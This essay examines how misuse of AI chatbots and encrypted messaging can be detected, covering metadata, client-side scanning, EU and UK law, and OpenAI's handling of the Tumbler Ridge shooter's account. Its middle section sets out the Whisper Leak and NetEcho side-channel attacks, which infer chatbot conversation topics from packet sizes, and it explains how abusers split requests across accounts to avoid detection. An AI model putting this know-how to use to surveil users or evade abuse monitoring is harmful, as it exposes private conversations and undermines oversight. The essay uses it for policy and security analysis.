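If each person a fraudster contacts independently has a 1% chance of reporting the account, the chance of at least one report is about 10% after ten people and over 99% after 500. The fraudster can divide the 500 targets among 50 accounts, so that each account has only about a 10% chance of being reported. But somebody will probably report one of the accounts, and the company can then look for other accounts that share its network or were registered in the same batch.

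Suppose someone uses a model to write instructions for making a weapon and sends them to an old friend who asked for them. WhatsApp can see one message between two people who often write to each other, which isn't enough to infer the subject. Neither of them will report the message, so franking, which lets a recipient prove what a message said, doesn't help.

*SEEK* (2026) starts from this limitation. It proposes a system that lets an authorised outside party search stored encrypted messages for a keyword and learn only whether the word is present. The search would not require either user's cooperation, but it would break the standard that nobody outside a conversation learns anything about its contents.

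CSAM falls in between. Two offenders who trade images in private are like the two friends with the weapon. But Pfefferkorn cites small-sample research by Facebook employees in which "non-malicious" sharers outnumbered malicious ones three to one. Some people share such images because the images outrage or amuse them, and recipients may be willing to report them. The children who use Report Remove are often in a similar position, since they want the image gone.

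### What an AI account gives away

An AI developer that does not store prompts, or cannot read them, may still be able to examine the account that sent them. Payment details and identity checks make it harder for someone to return after a ban, and they can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. In the earlier example, an attacker divided 30 suspicious requests among three accounts, which kept the odds that any one account belonged to an attacker at about 1 in 1,700. If all three accounts use the same payment card and the developer has kept its classifier's scores, it can combine the scores for all 30 requests and reach a probability of 66%.

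A shared IP address is weak evidence that one person controls several accounts, because thousands of students may use one university network. A shared payment card is stronger evidence, though parents pay for their children's accounts. Criminals can also use stolen cards or pay other people to open accounts for them. If they buy access through a reseller, the developer knows only who the reseller is.

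The volume and timing of requests are more useful for spotting resellers and stolen credentials. Suppose a company normally sends 2,000 requests each weekday from two offices, and one Sunday its API key is used to send 40,000 from a country where it has no staff. The developer can suspend the key and call the customer without reading any prompts. A thief who sends 100 requests a day during office hours, through a server near one of the offices, could easily go unnoticed. The criminals probably linked to ShinyHunters, described earlier, used one stolen key for about three weeks.

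Metadata and user reports are unlikely to draw attention to a person who pays for an account in their own name and asks a few questions about a dangerous pathogen. Their payment details would help the police find them only after something else had raised suspicion.

### Sharing signals between companies

Each company has only part of the evidence when a scam moves between services, as the Cambodian task scam did. A messaging company may have a phone number that several people have reported, while an AI developer has an account registered to the same number that translates Chinese into Swahili all day. Neither fact proves much by itself, since the account could belong to a translator and the reports could be the work of an angry former partner, but together they are a good reason to investigate.

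Companies can share such details without decrypting anyone's messages. Lantern, a program launched in 2023 by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, does this to combat the sexual exploitation of children. Members exchange signals such as usernames, email addresses and hashes of known images. A company that receives a signal is supposed to treat it as a lead and investigate before acting.

Fraud investigators have cooperated case by case, including when WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead in the Poipet case. A permanent system like Lantern for AI-assisted fraud could act faster, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a journalist's phone number as a scammer's and others trust the label, the journalist may lose several accounts at once, with no obvious place to appeal. Each company should therefore record where a signal came from and require its own evidence before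 closing an account. Sharing adds little for private exchanges, because no company has a signal to share.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Metadata can sometimes reveal what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or demonstrated this with AI chatbots. They examined what an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could learn from traffic encrypted in transit.

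Chatbots usually send an answer a piece at a time as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a small constant. An observer therefore sees the size and timing of each packet, which together form a rough outline of the answer.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces so that a service couldn't reuse an earlier answer. Then they trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

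The projected results are for a network where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could find between 5% and 20% of those conversations with 100% precision, meaning that every conversation it flagged was about money laundering. For eight models, it could find half of them with the same precision. Google's and Amazon's models were generally harder to attack.

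The 100% figure is fragile, however. For several models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm would explain this if the test contained about 2,343 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary question in 2,343 has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 2,343 such questions, and would then appear perfect. On the projected network, if it found a fifth of the target conversations, only about 4.5% of its alerts would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about the projection, and note that a real attacker might do better by collecting more data or watching the same person several times. The study is convincing evidence that traffic reveals something about the topic, but weaker evidence that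 a government could search a whole country's traffic without accusing many innocent people.

Even a correct alert would be weak evidence of misuse. The test questions included "Is it a no-no to launder money?", which a student or a worried bookkeeper is more likely to ask than a money launderer.

The researchers began notifying the affected providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably removed the practical risk from current techniques. Sending several words at once or inserting fake packets also helped, but no defence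 worked completely.

*NetEcho* (2025) examined seven AI deployments, found the existing defences ineffective, and reconstructed both questions and answers with an average attack success rate of 95%. It appeared in October, the same month as Microsoft's fix, so it may not have tested all the newest defences. Still, a service that promises confidentiality should not assume random padding is enough.

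A company could in theory use this technique to look for misuse in AI chats it cannot read, but that would be a bad use of it. The company would be breaking its promise of confidentiality to get a guess about the topic, and would have no text to check the guess against.

### The privacy cost of metadata

Whisper Leak is an extreme example of how metadata can expose private information. In a more ordinary case, a woman messages a helpline for abused partners, then a divorce lawyer, and then starts connecting from a new address at night. Anyone who sees those records can guess what is happening without reading her messages. A list of a journalist's contacts may be enough to identify a source. If a company collects such records to catch fraudsters, a government can demand them and an employee can misuse them.

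Other users can sometimes exploit metadata as well. In *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026), researchers tracked a member of their own team by sending unusual messages, such as reactions to messages that did not exist. They tested accounts on WhatsApp, Signal and Threema, another encrypted messaging app. Because of E2EE, the companies could not recognise these messages on their servers and could see only the volume and pattern of traffic. This made it harder for them to protect the person being tracked, although they could still limit how quickly anyone sends such messages.

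Signal keeps very little metadata, so it has little to hand over but also fewer clues about abuse. A relay like the one in Incognito Chat removes more metadata by hiding the user's IP address from the company that runs the model. Meta can still slow down someone who sends thousands of requests, but it can't link that person to a WhatsApp account that other users have reported. The user's internet provider can still see the size and timing of packets sent between the phone and the relay.

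Some checks need much less data than others. WhatsApp could use a counter that it deletes a minute later to catch an account that sends 100 messages in 15 seconds. But to recognise a scammer who returns with a new number after six months, it has to keep information about the old account for at least that long. Companies could reasonably keep such records for banned accounts and quickly delete them for everyone else. They would lose some ability to trace a network back to its earliest accounts, but would no longer need a long history of whom every user talks to.

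## Would scanning on the user's device help?

Metadata and user reports reveal little about a message that both people want to keep private, but the message is readable on both their phones. Client-side scanning uses software on a user's device to check content before the app encrypts it or after it is decrypted, and the software may report what it finds. WhatsApp's servers still couldn't read the messages they carry. But someone outside the conversation could learn about a message without breaking the encryption, so people disagree about how useful the encryption would still be.

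### What a scanner can look for

A scanner can compare files with a list, judge images it has never seen, or analyse text.

Comparing pictures requires a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes a photo or saves it in another format. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole fingerprint. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how scanning with perceptual hashes would work on phones. A child-protection organisation such as the IWF supplies hashes of known images, and the company sends the list to every phone in a software update. The phone then compares the hash of each picture with the list. A match would probably go through a second automated check on the company's server and then to a person, who could report it to the police or a clearinghouse.

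To find an image that is on no list, the phone needs a classifier, which developers train on prohibited and harmless pictures.

Scanning text is even harder. Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of some 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that a similar list on everyone's phone would get many hunters, gun collectors and writers reported. A language model can do better by following a whole conversation, such as one in which an adult asks for a child's age, then secrecy, then photographs. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, with access only to the owner's conversations. A server that can read everyone's mail can detect the same message arriving in thousands of accounts, which is one way spam filters work.

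### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known CSAM among the photos that American users uploaded to iCloud Photos. Abelson and colleagues call this the first concrete design for client-side scanning. The design did not apply to messages.

1. Apple would collect hashes from child-protection organisations and keep only those supplied by at least two organisations in different countries. It would scramble the list with a secret key and include it in the iPhone's operating system, where users could not read it.
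2. When Ana uploaded a photo, her phone would compute its perceptual hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash.
3. The phone would use the hash and the scrambled list to encrypt a small package, called a safety voucher, which included a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone would not learn whether the photo matched. Apple's server could remove the outer layer of encryption only if it did.
4. The inner layer needed a key belonging to Ana's account. Her phone would split this key into shares and put one in each voucher. Apple would need the shares from about 30 matching photos to put the key together.
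5. Apple could then see the low-resolution copies of the matching photos, but no others. If a reviewer confirmed that they were CSAM, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse.

The fourth step uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 30 determine a polynomial of degree 29. The phone chooses a random polynomial of degree 29 whose value at zero is the key, and puts one point on the curve in each voucher. Anyone with 30 points can calculate the polynomial and therefore the key. Someone with only 29 learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a suitable curve through those points.

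The threshold also protected users from accidental matches. Apple assumed that its software would wrongly match one photo in a million. If Ana had 100,000 harmless photos, she could expect 0.1 false matches, and if the errors were independent, her chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 1 in 10⁶². Apple published a far more cautious estimate of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. Errors stop being independent if someone produces them deliberately, and within weeks of the announcement researchers had made harmless pictures that NeuralHash wrongly matched to others. Apple had planned for this by adding a second, different hash on its server and a human reviewer.

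Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected, and Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. It dropped the plan in December 2022, the same day it announced optional E2EE for iCloud photos and backups. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple explained that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways in, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to searches for others. Critics had made the second argument from the start. Apple had answered in 2021 that it would refuse any government that asked it to extend the list, but by 2023 it apparently no longer wanted to depend on being able to refuse.

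### Scanning everyone's phone

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed case for going ahead with scanning on the user's device. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They stress that the paper is not government policy.

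Levy and Robinson think the debate has concentrated too much on offenders who swap known images, one of seven kinds of harm they describe. Others include grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online, and live abuse that people pay to watch and direct. Many reports come from another kind, images that people pass on in disgust or as a bad joke. A measure that works against one of these harms may be useless against another.

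Levy and Robinson also give figures for what reports from technology companies achieve. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021 and passed 102,842 of them to Britain's National Crime Agency. The agency referred 20,038 to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. In the same year, British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admit that they can't trace how many of these results came from the reports, so the figures are only an upper limit on the benefit, but they still make it hard to dismiss scanning as useless.

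They argue that metadata could not replace this evidence. If a company tells the police only that its software flagged an account as suspicious, officers have no image or message to justify a search or an arrest. Child-protection groups make similar arguments. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, cites the IWF's position that the technology for matching known images is effective, already in use and protects privacy. It also cites a coalition of child-rights advocates that wants EU law to permanently allow companies to search voluntarily for all kinds of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

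*Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by 14 authors including several inventors of modern cryptography, describes client-side scanning as bulk interception that runs on people's own phones and treats everyone as a suspect. A court-approved wiretap, by contrast, requires a reason to suspect someone. Unlike antivirus software, which searches a device to protect its owner, a scanner that reports to the authorities works against the owner. It could also search notes and photos that the owner never meant to send.

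Abelson and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that once the scanner is on every phone, only a policy decision prevents a government from adding other material to the list. They mention Australian police raids on journalists who had published images of war crimes, and countries where the authorities would search for political activists or LGBTQ+ content. Levy and Robinson answer that child-protection organisations in different countries could maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that every phone uses it and audits to confirm that it contains only child abuse images.

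This would make it much harder to add an image secretly, but it would not help if a parliament openly passed a law requiring a second list. Once a company has a scanner, it can no longer tell a government that it has no means of searching users' phones. There is some precedent on servers for expanding the kinds of content matched. Companies began matching CSAM hashes in 2009, and by the end of 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had agreed to share hashes of terrorist material. Many people would welcome that extension, and it mainly concerned social media posts, but it suggests that a tool built for one kind of content is convenient to reuse for another.

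A scanner also gives attackers another target. Abelson and colleagues recall how French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, an encrypted app popular with drug dealers, by using its trusted update server to send out an altered version. Criminals or a foreign government could try the same with a scanner, or could bribe someone who maintains the list it checks against. Levy and Robinson reply that every part of a messaging service has to be built properly, and they have a point, since WhatsApp already has an update server that someone could misuse. But a scanner would add an official channel for the phone to report on its owner, and misuse of that channel might look normal.

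People who want to evade these scanners often can. Levy and Robinson accept that this is a problem when two offenders exchange images. Evasion matters much less in grooming, because the software can run on the child's phone and the child has no reason to interfere with it.

Their proposal for grooming is therefore quite different from Apple's. A language model on the child's phone would detect that a conversation was becoming dangerous, warn the child and suggest reporting it. No message would leave the phone unless the child agreed. The two papers are closest on grooming and furthest apart on images shared by willing offenders. For those images, a scanner is useful only if it reports the phone's owner, and it has to search everyone's phone to find the offenders.

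### Ten million false alarms a day

Suppose a messaging service carries 10 billion messages a day, and one in a million is prohibited. A classifier on every phone catches 90% of the prohibited messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the classifier would be a good one. Each day it would produce

10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 true flags

and

9,999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10 million false flags.

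About one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If each flag took 30 seconds to review, the service would need about 10,400 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. In 2021 Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for all its content, according to Abelson and colleagues. The reviewers would also spend almost all their time looking at private messages from people who had done nothing wrong.

For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless messages. Apple assumed a similar error rate for matching known images, and still wanted 30 matches before anyone reviewed them.

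The service could use Apple's threshold and ignore any account with fewer than 30 flags in a year. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would average about 11 false flags a year. If the errors were independent, fewer than two people in a million would reach 30 by chance. But a classifier tends to make the same mistakes on similar messages. A nurse who discusses children's injuries, or a father who sends bath-time photos to the grandparents, might have 1% of their messages flagged and would pass the threshold in about 100 days. An offender who sent one prohibited image a month would usually stay below it. A threshold works well against someone with a large collection of known images, which is the case Apple designed it for.

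A more promising approach is to scan only where misuse is common. If 1% of first messages from unknown numbers were scams, about 90% of the first messages the same classifier flagged would be scams. This approach would also avoid scanning conversations between friends and relatives, which make up most of the traffic.

### AI-generated images and text

The 2021 and 2022 papers mostly deal with material that someone has already found and put on a list. The hash of a newly generated image can be added to the list only after an organisation such as the IWF finds the image. Scanners can then recognise later copies. Hash matching could therefore slow the spread of popular AI-generated collections, which matters now that analysts are finding more AI-generated images, but it would not detect new pictures that a person generates for each exchange.

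Fake nudes of real people raise the same problem. A child can report one through Report Remove and have it hashed, but usually only after somebody has shared it. A classifier can detect nudity, but it can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old or determine from the picture whether an adult consented to the image.

There is no agreed list for text, and one would be of little use against a model that can word every message differently. A classifier has to distinguish honest requests for money from plausible scams, and plans to use a poison from thrillers or chemistry homework. The most dangerous messages are the rarest. If one message in a billion contained real instructions for a weapon, the classifier in the example would catch nine a day, along with the same 10 million false flags.

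| Material | Could a list find it? | What a classifier would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM that analysts have already found, including AI-generated images | Yes | Nothing |
| Newly generated CSAM | No | Whether the picture shows a child, and whether it is sexual |
| Fake nude of a real adult | Only after someone reports it | Whether the person consented |
| Scam message written by a model | Only exact copies | Whether a believable request is honest |
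| Instructions for a weapon | No | Whether the text is accurate and dangerous, and why someone is sending it |
| Prompt to a model on a home computer | No | Nothing, because no messaging app handles the prompt |

The move from lists to classifiers also weakens Levy and Robinson's answer about scope. Auditors can check that every entry on a list is an image of child abuse, but a classifier has no entries to check. Cryptography can prove that all phones have the same classifier, and auditors can test it on thousands of examples, but they can't rule out that it also detects other things. A government that wanted to find a certain kind of protest leaflet could ask for additional training, which would be much harder to detect than a hash added to a list.

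A scanner in a messaging app would also miss much of the misuse described earlier. It could detect the scam text being sent to the target, but it would not have access to the prompts that produced it. To catch someone running an open-weight model at home, the scanner would have to be part of the computer's operating system and monitor whatever the owner typed. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner could do this, and it would be far more intrusive than checking photos before upload. For a chat like Meta's Incognito Chat, a scanner on the phone would add little, because the software in the trusted execution environment (TEE) already has the readable text and could run a larger classifier on it.

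### Warnings that stay on the phone

Apple did release another feature it had announced in August 2021, Communication Safety, which checks photos for nudity when a child's device receives them or is about to send them. If it finds any, it blurs the picture, warns the child and offers ways to get help. Apple does not learn that the warning appeared.

Apple also planned at first to notify the parents of children under 13 who went on to view or send the picture. It dropped the notifications before release because critics feared for children with violent or hostile parents. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives, and that gay and transgender children in particular may need privacy at home.

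*EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a commenter who distinguishes Communication Safety, which tries to stop children from receiving and sending nudity, from the proposed European law, which aims to catch adults who share CSAM. The software may be similar, but different people learn the result.

Google's Scam Detection, which it extended to text messages in 2025, does something similar for adults. A model on the Android phone examines conversations with numbers that are not among the user's contacts. If a chat starts to resemble a scam, for example when a friendly stranger brings up fees, the phone shows a warning and lets the user block or report the sender. Google receives the recent messages only if the user reports the sender.

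Such warnings avoid several of the problems above. The phone examines the conversations in which scams are most common. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of Ana's time, whereas a false report might lead to the loss of an account or a visit from the police. Until Ana decides to share something, the warnings also meet Knodel and colleagues' condition that no third party should see or use the content.

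Abelson and colleagues argue that their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies. They are right that a later update could turn a warning into a report, and that the hardest part of building a surveillance system would then be done. But this seems too strong an objection to a warning that only the user sees, because the same reasoning would rule out spam filters on phones. Still, the company should let outside researchers check that the software cannot send reports, and users should be able to turn it off.

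In the Cambodian task scam, a phone that detected a demand for a deposit in exchange for wages could have warned the targets before they paid, whether or not a model had written the demand. But a warning only helps if someone in the conversation wants to be warned. Two offenders trading images would ignore it, and so would the two friends exchanging instructions for a weapon.

### What European law allows

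In the EU, a messaging company needs legal permission to scan private messages, even on its own servers. Since December 2020 the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered messaging apps and webmail. A temporary exemption let companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament refused to extend it by 311 votes to 228 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), and it lapsed after 3 April. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed "grave concerns" about losing this source of leads, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

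A new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, followed in July and lasts until 3 April 2028. Parliament had insisted on leaving out encrypted messages, according to CADE's *European Parliament supports narrower ePrivacy derogation for detecting child sexual abuse*. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for client-side scanning. A photo that Ana is about to send on WhatsApp is unencrypted on her phone, but WhatsApp will encrypt it, so on a plain reading the exemption does not allow Meta to scan it before she sends it.

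The regulation also limits what companies may do with messages they can read. They may not scan audio. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about, which is a difficult condition for a language model to meet. A person has to confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their error rates, with the first reports due early in 2027. Outsiders should then be able to use published rates instead of assumed ones, at least for unencrypted services.

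The permanent law has taken much longer. The European Commission's original proposal, from May 2022, included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, recounts how Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of argument. In 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, went further and dropped all compulsory scanning orders.

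The remaining dispute is over scanning that does not involve encryption. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes a choice between letting companies scan all their users voluntarily, which the Council favours, and making them scan suspects, which Parliament favours. Parliament also wants a judge to approve each search and the search to cover only known material. At least nine countries want voluntary scanning to include new images and grooming as well, according to the anoni.net digest's summary of a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. The Council presidency admitted after a September session that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages, according to Alexandersson (2026) in *Chat Control 2*.

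By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the law, and this was still the position in late November, but it may change. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a paper leaked on 1 December in which the Irish presidency proposes removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies scan on the device before encryption. Companies would not be required to scan, but those that wanted to, or that a government had pressured, would no longer face a clear prohibition. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

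The next negotiating session is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary exemption and its exclusion of E2EE will continue until April 2028. Both laws cover only child sexual abuse, so neither would authorise a search for AI-written scams or for AI help with weapons.

### What British law allows

Britain has kept the power to order scanning of private messages, which the EU has so far avoided. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. The Act contains no exception for E2EE. While the bill was in Parliament, Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption.

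Before issuing such an order, Ofcom must obtain an expert report on the service, and the technology must meet minimum accuracy standards approved by the government. In September 2023 a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could issue an order only where compliance was technically feasible. The statement calmed the dispute but did not change Ofcom's legal power. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024. Even a rule that software must correctly pass 99.9% of harmless messages would permit the 10 million false alarms a day in the earlier example.

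A separate British law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets the government secretly order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Home Office had used it to demand access to iCloud data protected by Apple's optional E2EE, including that of users abroad. Apple responded by withdrawing the option from Britain and challenging the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

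The dispute concerned access to stored data rather than scanning, but it is relevant to Apple's earlier promise to refuse requests to extend its list. A government made a secret demand, and Apple could avoid complying only by removing the protection from its customers. British users are left with ordinary iCloud backups, which Apple can read. Those backups help the police once they have a suspect, while a scanner on the phone would give them leads about people they did not suspect.

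### Instagram's way

A company can also regain access to messages by dropping E2EE. Since Instagram withdrew its optional encrypted chats in May 2026, Meta can examine all new direct messages there on its own servers. It can match hashes, run classifiers too large for a phone, compare messages across accounts and provide readable text in response to a search warrant. In the EU, these messages now appear to fall within the temporary exemption. Reuter lists Meta, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yubo as the five companies that scan voluntarily.

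If few people used the encryption option, as Meta says, removing it let Meta read only a small share of conversations again. Anyone who chose encryption to hide misuse can move to WhatsApp or Signal. Everyone else has lost the choice, and a hacker, a dishonest employee or a court can now get access to messages that Meta previously could not have handed over.

The argument for the change is stronger on Instagram than it would be on WhatsApp. Levy and Robinson observe that an app is of limited use for grooming if it does not let adults discover children they don't know. Instagram is built for finding strangers, and some of the children who use it will need protection from people who found them there. WhatsApp users mostly start with a phone number, but an adult who has met a child on Instagram can ask to continue on WhatsApp, where Meta will have the metadata and whatever the child reports.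 A warning on the child's phone may then be the only protection that can respond to the content of the conversation.

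## What reaches the police and regulators?

A company that can read its users' conversations can volunteer one to the police, which is called a referral. A court can also order the company to hand conversations over, and some laws require it to report certain incidents. In each case, the authorities can receive only what the company has noticed or kept.

### Tumbler Ridge

Police say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five students and a teacher at the town's school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier but had not told the police.

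In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explains that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A lawsuit on behalf of an injured 12-year-old alleges that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

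About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some recommended going to the police, but the company's leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints alleging that OpenAI's public relations team had made the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved.

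Van Rootselaar had meanwhile opened a second account. OpenAI has software for recognising banned users who return, but the software missed her. OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities released her name, and then gave the account to the police.

More access to conversations would not have helped with the first account, because OpenAI's staff had already read the flagged messages. They had to judge whether a stranger who wrote about violence was planning it. With the second account, OpenAI had the text but failed to connect it to someone it had banned.

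Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By then OpenAI had loosened its test for imminent risk, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She dated the work on them to "several months" before her letter but did not say when they took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, reviewing old bans under them might have turned up the account in time.

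Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when reviewing high-risk cases, but Engadget could not establish whether he had agreed to revisit old cases (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*). A company can do such a review only if it has kept the flagged conversations.

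OpenAI also promised Canada a direct police contact, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its software's thresholds. In October it announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes restrictions on reconstructing past mass attacks and more cautious answers to users whose recent chats contain warning signs. Adjusting answers in this way requires the system to retain information from those chats.

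In February, Canada's ministers said they would consider new laws if OpenAI did not find better ways to alert the police (Osman, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general was still asking the federal government for a new law in September. The province had just sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026). A call eight months before the attack would have given the police a chance to act, but nobody can know what they would have done.

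### How often companies call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a flagged conversation reaches the police. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A looser rule for referring accounts to the police will catch more attackers but also report more harmless people. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten of those users will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 50 accounts, including three future attackers, while a loose one might refer 2,000, including eight. The loose rule gives the police a chance to stop five more attacks, but it also refers 1,945 more people who would have hurt nobody. Some would be novelists, and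 others would be teenagers in distress who might stop confiding in anyone or anything after a visit from armed officers.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes three cases that show what is at stake in referral decisions. One is an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. Another is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the case.

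OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As late as August, a spokesperson had declined to give any number, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that there is no earlier figure for comparison. The figure also has no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is reporting too many people or too few. They would need to know how many accounts the reviewers examined and how often the police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

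Anthropic also voluntarily reports users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such reports within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa finds no published threshold for either report.

Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wants companies to disclose their criteria and publish yearly totals, but warns against "opening the police-reporting floodgates". A health ethics researcher writing in The Tyee (2026) compares OpenAI's decision to one a therapist might face. Therapists in many places have a legal duty to act when a patient seriously threatens someone, and have training and professional rules to guide them. The researcher argues that OpenAI made a "clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make", with no guidance from Canadian law.

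Geist's request for published criteria seems more urgent than the one for totals. Totals can show that a company has changed its behaviour, but users need to know beforehand what might lead it to report them to the police. OpenAI's phrase about imminent and credible risk is a start, though it would have described the old policy about as well as the new one.

### When a court demands the chats

The police can also begin with a suspect and ask the company for records. OpenAI (2026) requires American officers to have a subpoena or court order for details such as a user's name and payment information, and a search warrant for prompts and answers. In an emergency where there is a danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without a warrant. It tells the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids this or an exception applies, such as an emergency. Foreign police often have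 to go through a treaty between governments, which can be slow.

Because a warrant takes time, police can first ask the company to preserve a user's chats. If Ana deletes a chat on 1 March, OpenAI would normally erase it by the end of the month. A valid preservation request on 20 March requires OpenAI to keep its copy for 90 days, until 18 June, and an extension moves that date to 16 September. The police still need a warrant to read it. Christakis observes that preservation quietly keeps chats that users have deleted or made temporary. It cannot recover a conversation that the company has already erased or never stored.

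The table shows how many requests each company received and, in brackets, how many led to disclosure, where the company has published that number. The figures come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for late 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
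| Prompts and answers | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Account details only | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
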